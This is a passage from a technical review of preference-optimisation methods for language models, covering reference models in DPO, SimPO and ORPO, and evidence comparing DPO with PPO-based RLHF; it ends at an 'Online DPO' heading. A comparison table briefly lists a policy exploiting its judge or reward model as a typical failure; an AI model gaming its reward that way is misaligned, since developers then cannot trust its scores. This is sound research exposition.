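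On AlpacaEval 2, Lee and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% with Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 40.3% for DPO. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the figures are 35.6% and 26.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the lead with Mistral was only 0.9 points. They took the DPO scores from an earlier paper rather than running the two methods side by side. An older method, β-DPO, does roughly the reverse, raising β when margins are large, and it too reportedly improves on DPO, reaching 43.4% with Llama. The two methods aren't exact opposites, because β-DPO sets β for whole batches, but since both reportedly beat DPO, it is hard to credit the reasoning behind either rule.

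ε-DPO also gives up one of DPO's savings. A developer can normally store two reference log-probabilities per pair and discard the reference model. Mixing scores requires the reference's score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 64 million numbers for one 500-token response.

### Does a stronger reference help?

The reference doesn't have to be the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55% on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40%. The table gives the best result across all values of β.

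| Model in training | Reference: its own SFT model | Reference: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Reference: Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.25% | 20.25% | 15.37% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.46% | 7.85% | 11.17% |

They conclude that a stronger reference helps if it is similar enough to the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tülu 2 comes from Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3. The reference and the model being trained can have different tokenisers (the components that split text into tokens), as Llama 3 and Tülu 2 do, because DPO uses only the total probability of each response.

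Four combinations are weak evidence for a rule about similarity, and Tülu 2's gain of 0.7 points is within the sampling error. Mistral-7B's gain is larger, but the trained model is no better than its reference, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, so a developer who already has that reference could use it instead.

The best β in both successful combinations was 1, which suggests that the reference served more as a better model to copy than as a starting point to stay near. When the reference isn't a copy of the starting policy, margins don't start at zero. Suppose the reference's gap on a pair is 6 nats and the policy's is 1. The margin is −5, and at β = 1 the gradient weight is 0.99. If the gaps are swapped, the weight is 0.007. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the policy's gap is smaller than the reference's and gives very little weight to the rest.

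A strong model can also be a poor reference for text that it wouldn't have written. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to prefer one of two actions proposed by a larger teacher. Using the teacher as the reference didn't help. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the teacher having to score actions that follow the small model's reasoning, where the teacher's probabilities are unreliable.

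### Pairs on which the reference is wrong

A reference model often gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Suppose its log-probability gap on a pair, preferred minus rejected, is −5 nats, and training has brought the policy's gap to −1. The policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability, but the DPO margin is already +4, so the gradient is shrinking.

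Yuan and colleagues correct this by replacing the reference's gap with max(0, gap). This changes the loss only when the reference ranks the pair opposite to the label, in which case the gap is set to zero, as if the reference gave both responses equal probability. In the example, the margin becomes −1 − 0 = −1, and the weight stays above one half until the policy ranks the pair correctly.

| β | Weight with DPO | Weight with the correction |
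|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The correction hardly matters here at β = 0.01, the value used in Yuan and colleagues' most controlled experiment. But whole responses can differ by much more than 5 nats. If the reference's gap is −200 nats and the policy's is −100, the weights at the same β are 0.27 and 0.73.

In that experiment, DPO and the corrected loss started from the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B and used the same reference, data and learning rate.

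| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Held-out pairs ranked correctly by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| DPO with the correction | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

Yuan and colleagues report that their full method improves on DPO by an average of 41.2%, but this figure includes the effect of two other changes. They replaced the reference with a model already trained on preferences, and they subtracted a constant of 10 nats from every margin. On Llama 3, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Without these two changes, the lead was 4.7 points.

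Some of the reference's apparent mistakes may only reflect length. Yuan and colleagues calculate gaps from total log-probabilities, which fall with every extra token. If each token lowers the total by about 1 nat, a preferred response of 300 tokens has a gap of −100 against a rejected one of 200 tokens, even though its tokens are no less likely on average. The correction then pushes the policy to make the long response as likely as the short one. The results for Mistral 7B Instruct fit this explanation, since the full method raised the raw win rate by 16.5 points but the length-controlled rate by only 3.8.

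The label may also be wrong when the reference is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their correction could then amplify the error, because it removes the only term in the loss that counts against the label. This risk matters when labels are as noisy as InstructGPT's were.

### References that change during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues' trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) updates the reference as training proceeds. It has two versions:

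- A soft update moves the reference's parameters a little way towards the policy's, so the new reference is α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.
- A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy after a fixed number of steps.

Lee and colleagues explain that TR-DPO's developers attribute over-optimisation to the shape of the loss, which flattens as margins grow and then does little to limit further drift. Moving the reference closer to the policy brings margins back towards zero, where the loss curves most.

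The formula for the best policy shows what this does to the pull. Suppose each round reaches its optimum for the same reward and the result becomes the next reference. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), up to normalisation, and the second multiplies them by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy is

π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

If the rewards stay the same, k rounds at β, each using the previous round's model as its reference, reach the same optimum as a single round at β/k. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, one round at β = 5 gives C a probability of 0.26, while five rounds give it 0.53, the same as one round at β = 1. Updating the reference therefore weakens the pull towards the original model, even though β stays fixed.

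Yuan and colleagues found that TR-DPO beat DPO by 1.4 to 7.5 points on the length-controlled measure across four versions of Mistral and Llama 3. They tried only two values of β for DPO, 0.01 and 0.1, so a fixed reference with a better β might have reduced the difference. Lee and colleagues compared the methods at several values of β with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data. TR-DPO moved further from the original reference than DPO or ε-DPO did, and at the same divergence it performed worse than ε-DPO.

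Iterative DPO updates the data as well as the reference. In each round, the current policy generates new responses, a judge ranks them, and the policy becomes the reference for the next round. The new responses help with the coverage problem, but any mistake the policy has learned becomes part of the next reference.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested this by flipping some of the labels in every round. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 12,000 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against the SFT model. In the last column, the reference for each new round is a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, with the weights learned from preference pairs.

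| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |

Every round improved the policy when the labels were clean, but the third round undid some of the progress when 10% or 30% of labels were flipped. The 1.8-point drop at 10% noise is about the size of the sampling error on 1,000 test prompts, but the same policy fell from 57.4% to 51.1% on prompts from a different dataset, which is harder to attribute to sampling error. An equal-weight average of past policies also prevented the drop, reaching 63.7% in the third round at 10% noise.

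Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that accumulate in the reference. Their merging results support this, because they changed only how they built the reference. But they don't report ordinary DPO over the same three rounds with the SFT model frozen as the reference, so the experiment doesn't show whether freezing would have worked as well as merging.

### What the loss assumes without a reference

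The simplest way to remove the reference is to delete its two terms from the DPO loss, which leaves

−log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x))

If the two responses have equal length, removing the reference from the DPO loss is equivalent to using a uniform reference, which gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a uniform reference gives any response of L tokens a probability of 1/V^L. This adds L log V to both log-ratios, and the two terms cancel in the margin.

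If the preferred and rejected responses differ in length, the reference terms don't cancel. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each additional token in the preferred response would add 11.8 nats to the margin under a uniform reference. The reference-free loss omits this correction, so it favours short responses more than DPO with a uniform reference does.

A uniform reference also changes the RLHF objective. For responses of a fixed length,

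KL(π ‖ uniform) = L log V − H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. The first term is constant, so penalising this divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the reference-free loss, which optimises expected reward plus β times entropy. The pull is now towards randomness instead of towards a model that can write.

Suppose that, besides A, B and C with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, there are 1,000 nonsensical responses with a reward of −2. At β = 1, the best policy with a uniform reference produces nonsense 92% of the time, because nonsensical responses are so numerous. If the reference is an SFT model that produces nonsense once in a thousand responses, the best policy produces it about once in 20,000.

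Real training doesn't reach the uniform optimum. The policy starts as the SFT model and takes a limited number of small steps, so the SFT model restrains it even without appearing in the loss. In Liu and colleagues' test of the plain reference-free loss on Mistral-7B, this restraint helped but wasn't enough. The best score was 12.84%, above the SFT model's 7.57% but below DPO's 16.25%, and the responses were twice as long as DPO's. The loss also needed a β of 100. At that value, the weight on a pair is almost zero once the policy favours the preferred response by 0.1 nats, so the loss acts mainly on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

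### SimPO and ORPO

Methods that drop the reference usually add something in its place. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, uses the average log-probability per token and a target margin γ. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the loss on a pair is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, while the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The rejected response is more likely by 30 nats in total. Per token, the preferred one leads by −0.8 − (−1.0) = 0.2 nats. With β = 10 and γ = 1, the loss is −log σ(2 − 1), or 0.31. Averaging removes the built-in penalty on long responses, and the target keeps the weight above one half until the lead reaches γ/β, here 0.1 nats per token. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows beyond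 that, so the target isn't a stopping point as it is in IPO.

SimPO's β isn't directly comparable to DPO's because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. Yuan and colleagues tried values of 2 and 10, which look much larger than DPO's. For two responses of 200 tokens each, they correspond to 0.01 and 0.05, close to the best values that Liu and colleagues found for DPO.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in the same year, adds an SFT term instead. Let p(y) be the average probability per token, exp(log π(y | x)/|y|), and let odds(y) be p(y)/(1 − p(y)). The loss is

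−log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log [odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)])

The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred response, and λ weights the preference term. In the example, the average probabilities are 0.45 and 0.37, so the preferred response's odds are 1.4 times the rejected one's. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Its SFT term keeps the policy close to the preferred responses in the data, which serves part of the reference model's purpose.

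### Comparisons with and without a reference

SimPO's developers reported clear gains over DPO, and later tests partly confirm them. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, compared the two on Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores from Sun, from Yuan and colleagues, and from SimPO's developers, whose scores are given as reproduced by Lee and colleagues.

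| Source | Model | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO's developers, in Lee and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 24.9% | 34.8% |
| SimPO's developers, in Lee and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 41.3% | 43.1% |
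| Yuan and colleagues | Mistral Nemo 12B | 50.4% | 52.1% | 49.2% | 46.4% |
| Sun | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 41.8% | 44.0% | 39.5% | 37.7% |
| Sun | Gemma 2 9B | 66.9% | 73.1% | 70.4% | 66.1% |

SimPO leads in every length-controlled comparison, by 1.7 to 6.2 points, but loses three of the seven raw ones. In Sun's runs, its answers were about 8% shorter than DPO's, so which method did better there depends on how far one trusts the length correction. DPO's length-controlled score for Mistral 7B Instruct differs by more than 8 points between two sources, which exceeds SimPO's largest length-controlled lead. Tuning DPO well seems to matter at least as much as choosing between the two methods.

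Other results suggest that length normalisation is a more likely source of SimPO's gain than removing the reference. In the comparison by SimPO's developers, ORPO scored 24.5% with Mistral and 28.5% with Llama, below DPO both times. CPO, which adds an SFT term to the plain reference-free loss, also did worse than DPO. RainbowPO uses length normalisation like SimPO but keeps a modified reference. In Yuan and colleagues' four main settings, it scored within 3 points of SimPO, higher in two and lower in two.

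The choice of β can reverse the ranking of ORPO and DPO. ORPO's published Mistral-7B model scores 14.7%, higher than the 13.42% of Zephyr, a DPO model trained at β = 0.1. But Liu and colleagues' DPO model, trained from the same SFT model as Zephyr at β = 0.01, reached 16.25%.

Sun's own method adds the reference's most likely answer to each prompt as a third response, and penalises the policy for giving that answer whenever the policy still ranks the labelled pair wrongly. Its length-controlled scores, 46.4% with Llama and 78.2% with Gemma, are higher than SimPO's. The reference can evidently still be useful, though here it is partly an example of what to move away from.

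Chat benchmarks reveal little about factual reliability, which *The Alignment Paradox* measures with 22,267 questions. The paper used each method in the table to train the same Mistral model for one pass over 3,000 pairs. "Capped DPO" is the paper's own proposal.

| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| DPO | 1,641 | 47.1% |
| SimPO | 1,687 | 45.4% |
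| Capped DPO | 1,580 | 47.7% |

The paper concludes that the reference has a stabilising role. The counts of confident errors are weak support, because SimPO made only 46 more than DPO, or 0.2% of the questions, and what appears to be the same DPO setting gave 1,630 such errors in another of the paper's tests. The 1.7-point fall in accuracy is more convincing, because it amounts to nearly 400 questions. But SimPO also differs from DPO in its length normalisation and target margin, and the test used one value of γ and a learning rate at least five times as high as those in Yuan and colleagues' runs. The results show that SimPO can reduce factual accuracy more than DPO does, but not that the missing reference is the cause.

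Capped DPO keeps the reference and stops rewarding a pair once β × margin reaches a ceiling, which is lower for prompts where the reference is uncertain about its first token. Its advantage over ordinary DPO grew with longer training, and after eight passes it made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 for ordinary DPO. Most of the benefit comes from having a ceiling rather than from adjusting it to the reference's uncertainty. In a smaller test on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO made 153 confident errors, DPO with a fixed ceiling made 142, and DPO with the adjusted ceiling made 138.

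## How does DPO compare with reinforcement learning from human feedback?

DPO and RLHF start from the same preference pairs and aim for the same objective, but RLHF also fits a separate reward model and trains the policy on its own newly generated responses. Online DPO is an intermediate method that applies DPO's loss to new pairs of responses from the current policy, labelled by a reward model or another judge.

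| | Offline DPO | Online DPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in training | Policy | Policy | Reward model, then policy and critic |
| Source of responses | Fixed dataset | Current policy | Current policy |
| Source of feedback | Labels in the dataset | Reward model, checker or other judge | Reward model |
| Where the reference enters | Log-ratios of the labelled responses | Log-ratios of the new pairs | KL penalty on the new responses |
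| Models in memory | Policy, and the reference unless its log-probabilities are stored | Policy, reference and usually a judge | Policy, critic, reward model and reference |
| Main cost | Forward and backward passes | Writing new responses | Writing new responses and training the critic |
| Typical failure | Probability moves to responses nobody labelled | Policy exploits the judge | Policy exploits the reward model, or training is unstable |

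A model writes responses slowly because it produces them one token at a time, but it can score a finished response in a single pass. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) advises developers to choose PPO only if they can afford four to eight times the training cost.

### When the policy can't express the optimum

The derivation of DPO guarantees the same optimum as RLHF only if the policy can express that optimum. When the policy can't, which is called misspecification, DPO finds the closest fit to the labels. Gopalan and colleagues show that how often each pair appears in the data can then determine which response the policy favours.

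The example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Training can make B more likely only by making A less likely. The table shows the policy each method produces at β = 1 with unlimited, correctly distributed labels.

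| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A against B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B against C | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
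| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

When most pairs compare A with C, DPO learns correctly that A is better than C. But the only way for this policy to express that is to raise θ, which pushes down B, the best response. The trained policy is worse than the reference. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. RLHF avoids the problem because its reward model learns all three rewards first, and the second stage then looks for the best θ given those rewards. (It still needs enough comparisons involving B to learn B's reward.)

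A one-parameter policy is an extreme case. It is hard to say how often a model with billions of parameters has this problem, and the best evidence is indirect. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty steers these numbers towards changes in reward that wouldn't alter the RLHF optimum. In the example, the numbers can shift the rewards of A and B together relative to C's, so the A–C labels no longer determine θ. The proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF policy holds only when β is large.

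Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, before any preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large gains don't show that misspecification caused DPO's shortfall, since its thousands of extra adjustable numbers could also help by absorbing noisy labels. The language-model tests also didn't include RLHF, the method that AuxDPO is meant to imitate.

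### When the reward model is the weak link

A reward model can be too small, just as a policy can. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and RLHF in all four combinations, with each model either large enough or too small, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Policy can express the optimum | Policy can't express the optimum |
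|---|---|---|
| Reward model can express the true reward | RLHF and DPO tie | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| Reward model can't express the true reward | DPO does at least as well as RLHF | Either can win |

Sampling new responses doesn't always help DPO when the policy is too small. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO falls as far short as offline DPO. In the bottom-right cell, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same rewards, and online DPO can then outperform both.

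To check these predictions, they trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on a safety dataset and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. The models are tiny by current standards, but the experiment changes one component at a time, unlike most comparisons of DPO and PPO.

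Shi, Song and colleagues argue that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but DPO's policy has to encode, at every token, how much reward the rest of the response is likely to bring, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy.

Suppose responses are two tokens long and the model describes text with d features, of which only k affect the reward. With n preference pairs, the squared error of the learned reward shrinks like (k log d)/n for a reward model that looks for a few relevant features, but no faster than d/n for DPO. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, k log d is about 345, so the reward model needs roughly a third as many pairs, ignoring constants. Achieving the (k log d)/n rate requires a search that is impractical with many features. The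 error of the practical method shrinks only with the square root of n, so the advantage is less certain in ordinary use. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, though, an ordinary reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

### What the data must cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) identified a different reason for the methods to separate, which applies even if both learn the reward equally well on the data. They assume that the responses in the pairs come from the reference, and they measure coverage by the largest value that π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) takes over all prompts and responses. (The coverage coefficient in χPO's guarantee is an average of the same ratio.) They define two conditions:

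- Global coverage means that the ratio is at most C_glo for every policy.
- Local coverage means that the ratio is at most C_ε for every policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most ε.

Let J be the RLHF objective calculated with the true rewards. Suppose that each method's learned reward has a mean squared error of at most e on responses from the reference, which is the most that training on such responses can promise. Up to constants, the shortfall from the best policy π* is then at most

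DPO: J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C_glo · √e

RLHF: J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C_ε · √e, with ε = 2R/β

The second bound also requires the learned rewards to lie between −R and R. Since C_ε is never larger than C_glo, RLHF's bound is never worse than DPO's for the same error.

Both proofs compare the true and learned rewards on two responses, one from the best policy and one from the trained policy. Each response can be up to C times as likely as it is under the reference, so the squared error can grow by a factor of up to C², and its square root by a factor of up to C. The methods differ in which policies the data must cover. The gain in learned reward is at most 2R, so the earlier bound of Δr/β limits the KL divergence of RLHF's policy from the reference to 2R/β. RLHF can't produce policies beyond that limit, so the data needn't cover them.

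DPO does not bound the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that if global coverage fails, a policy's implicit reward can be accurate on the reference's responses while its objective is minus infinity. The same result holds for IPO. Suppose the reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C, and A and B both have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward that is too low by 0.1 on both A and B corresponds to a log-ratio of −1. The probabilities of A and B then fall to 0.18 each, and C gets the remaining 0.63. The mean squared error on the reference's responses is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite. RLHF would not produce this policy, because it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own samples, which would include C.

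Language models give every response some probability, so C_glo is finite, but it is too large to be useful. A response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 10^−30. If any available policy always gave that response, C_glo would be at least 10^30.

RLHF's advantage is smaller than the contrast suggests. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence can reach 20 nats, and a policy within that distance can always give a response that the reference model gives two times in a billion. C_ε is then at least 500 million. Huang and colleagues' objection that the KL penalty grows too slowly applies here too. Song and colleagues suspect that data covering only the best policy are not enough for RLHF, and they concede that a reward model with no limit on its scores could fail just as DPO does. Part of the separation therefore comes from clipping or normalising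 rewards, a common step in RLHF that DPO leaves out.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that coverage isn't enough if the policy has too few parameters. In their example, the policy has one parameter, and DPO can do worse than the reference model even though the coverage coefficient C_glo is only 3. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result because they assume an accurate implicit reward, which the one-parameter policy can't provide.

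Training can also improve a policy by making responses outside the data more likely. In an example from Song and colleagues, the policy describes three responses by two features, valued at (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If labellers prefer the second response to the third, training raises the weight on the first feature and lowers the weight on the second. The first response, which no labeller saw, gains the most. The probabilities might move from one third each to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Both labelled responses have become less likely, but if people value the first feature, the most likely response is now the best one.

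### Adding the missing KL penalty

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) gives DPO the penalty that its loss lacks. Each training step has two parts:

- It computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs.
- It samples new responses from the current policy and adds λ times their estimated KL divergence from the reference.

The new responses need no labels, so HyPO doesn't require a reward model or a critic, though generating the responses takes compute. HyPO was tested on summarising Reddit posts, using two Pythia models and three random seeds. Training took one pass over the data, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

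| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO produced better summaries than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. In the general chat experiment, which trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

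These results suggest that measuring the penalty on the policy's own samples is useful in itself. But Song and colleagues note that HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's in earlier work with the same set-up. A KL penalty can discourage an unfamiliar response, but it doesn't measure whether the response is good. That requires a reward model or another judge.

### The first experiments favoured DPO

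In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on every task they tried. In the most controlled test, they trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They made 22 training runs across several methods, varying how strongly the policy was held to the reference model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference, even when PPO could use the true reward directly.

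To compare DPO and PPO on summarising Reddit posts, both were used to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). PPO's summaries got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's declined less. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The same models then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in training, and DPO's win rate was 36% to PPO's 26%.

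These results showed that DPO could compete with PPO despite being much simpler, but the PPO baselines may have been weak. In the dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues found no setting in which a publicly available PPO model beat the Pythia 2.8B base model, and they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough stand-in for PPO. On film reviews, PPO lost to DPO even with the true reward, so the weak reward model that Shi, Song and colleagues suggest as the cause can't fully explain DPO's lead. Poor tuning of PPO is a more likely cause, and later work supports this.

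### PPO with better tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that three changes made a large difference to PPO: normalising the advantages (how much better each response did than the critic predicted), using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. The table shows the share of programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved in five attempts, and the reward-model score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

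| Training | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| With large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Basic PPO made the model much worse at programming, and tuned PPO made it better. A comparison between DPO and a poorly tuned PPO is therefore weak evidence about the methods themselves.

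Tuned PPO beat DPO in all of the study's tests. On the dialogue data, DPO scored 0.611 and PPO 0.718, and GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. The safety experiments are more useful for understanding the cause. They started from a Llama 2 model trained with SFT on general instructions, while the preference pairs came from a different source. Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a released model.

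| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated pairs | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

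Most of DPO's deficit in safety came from the mismatch between its starting model and the data. Moving the starting model closer to the data reduced the deficit, and using new pairs generated from the model itself eliminated it. This fits Song and colleagues' account. Helpfulness didn't recover in the same way, so the new pairs alone didn't make DPO match PPO.

Xu and colleagues also proved that the policies PPO can produce by maximising a fitted reward model are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. The additional policies, like those in the conflicting-votes example, give too much probability to responses outside the data. The theorem does not establish how often training produces them.

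Their most dramatic result came on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, where the SFT model solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4% and DPO none, because the DPO model wrote meaningless code. This result is also the hardest to interpret, since a score of zero looks more like a failed run than a measure of what DPO can do. PPO also received the test results directly as a reward, while DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. Iterative DPO, which used the model's own programs, solved only 3.2%.

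### The same data for both methods

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer comparison on general skills. They trained Tülu 2 13B with each method on each of five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs per dataset. PPO's reward model trained on the same pairs that DPO used, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset. They tested every model on 11 benchmarks.

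| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

PPO had a slightly higher overall average than DPO on all five datasets, and it also led in coding on each one. Its overall lead in safety is less reliable because it comes almost entirely from one dataset of public chatbot votes, where PPO led by 12.1 points. DPO was slightly ahead on safety across the other four. PPO-trained models were much more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain their lead in reasoning.

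The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, PPO led by 1.2 points, and no other dataset showed a larger gap. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites this work as evidence that DPO can match PPO with high-quality data, a claim these results don't support.

A better reward model only slightly increased PPO's advantage over DPO. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, but raised its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. If DPO's main weakness were the lack of an accurate reward model, a much stronger reward model should have widened PPO's lead by more.

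### Does fresh data explain the gap?

PPO differs from DPO in its loss, critic and reward model as well as its data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), isolated the effect of the data by training an offline and an online policy with the same loss, IPO. The offline policy trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs. The online policy trained on its own responses, labelled by a preference model that had been trained on the same pairs. The policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model was used in place of human judges.

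Tang and colleagues found that on all four datasets, the quality of both online and offline policies rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. But the online policies were generally better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak quality. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which, if anything, gave the offline policies an advantage. They didn't match the amount of computation used by the two methods.

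The researchers then tested whether better coverage explained the gap. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training, so the offline policy had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online one, in a different order. It came close to the online result on the chatbot votes but improved very little on the other three datasets. Training on pairs written by the final, high-quality online policy didn't help much either, but training on pairs generated by the SFT model, from which the offline policy started, did help.

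This complicates Song and colleagues' explanation. Their theorems describe what data can guarantee, and the shuffled data contained everything the online policy had learned from. The order seems to matter because feedback is most useful on responses the policy is currently likely to give. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the data doesn't have to match the current policy exactly.

The offline policies were also better at ranking responses but worse at writing them. They correctly ranked 60–70% of the pairs in the preference dataset, while the online policies correctly ranked about 50% or fewer. As in the Pythia experiments on overoptimisation, ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of a policy's output.

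### Online DPO

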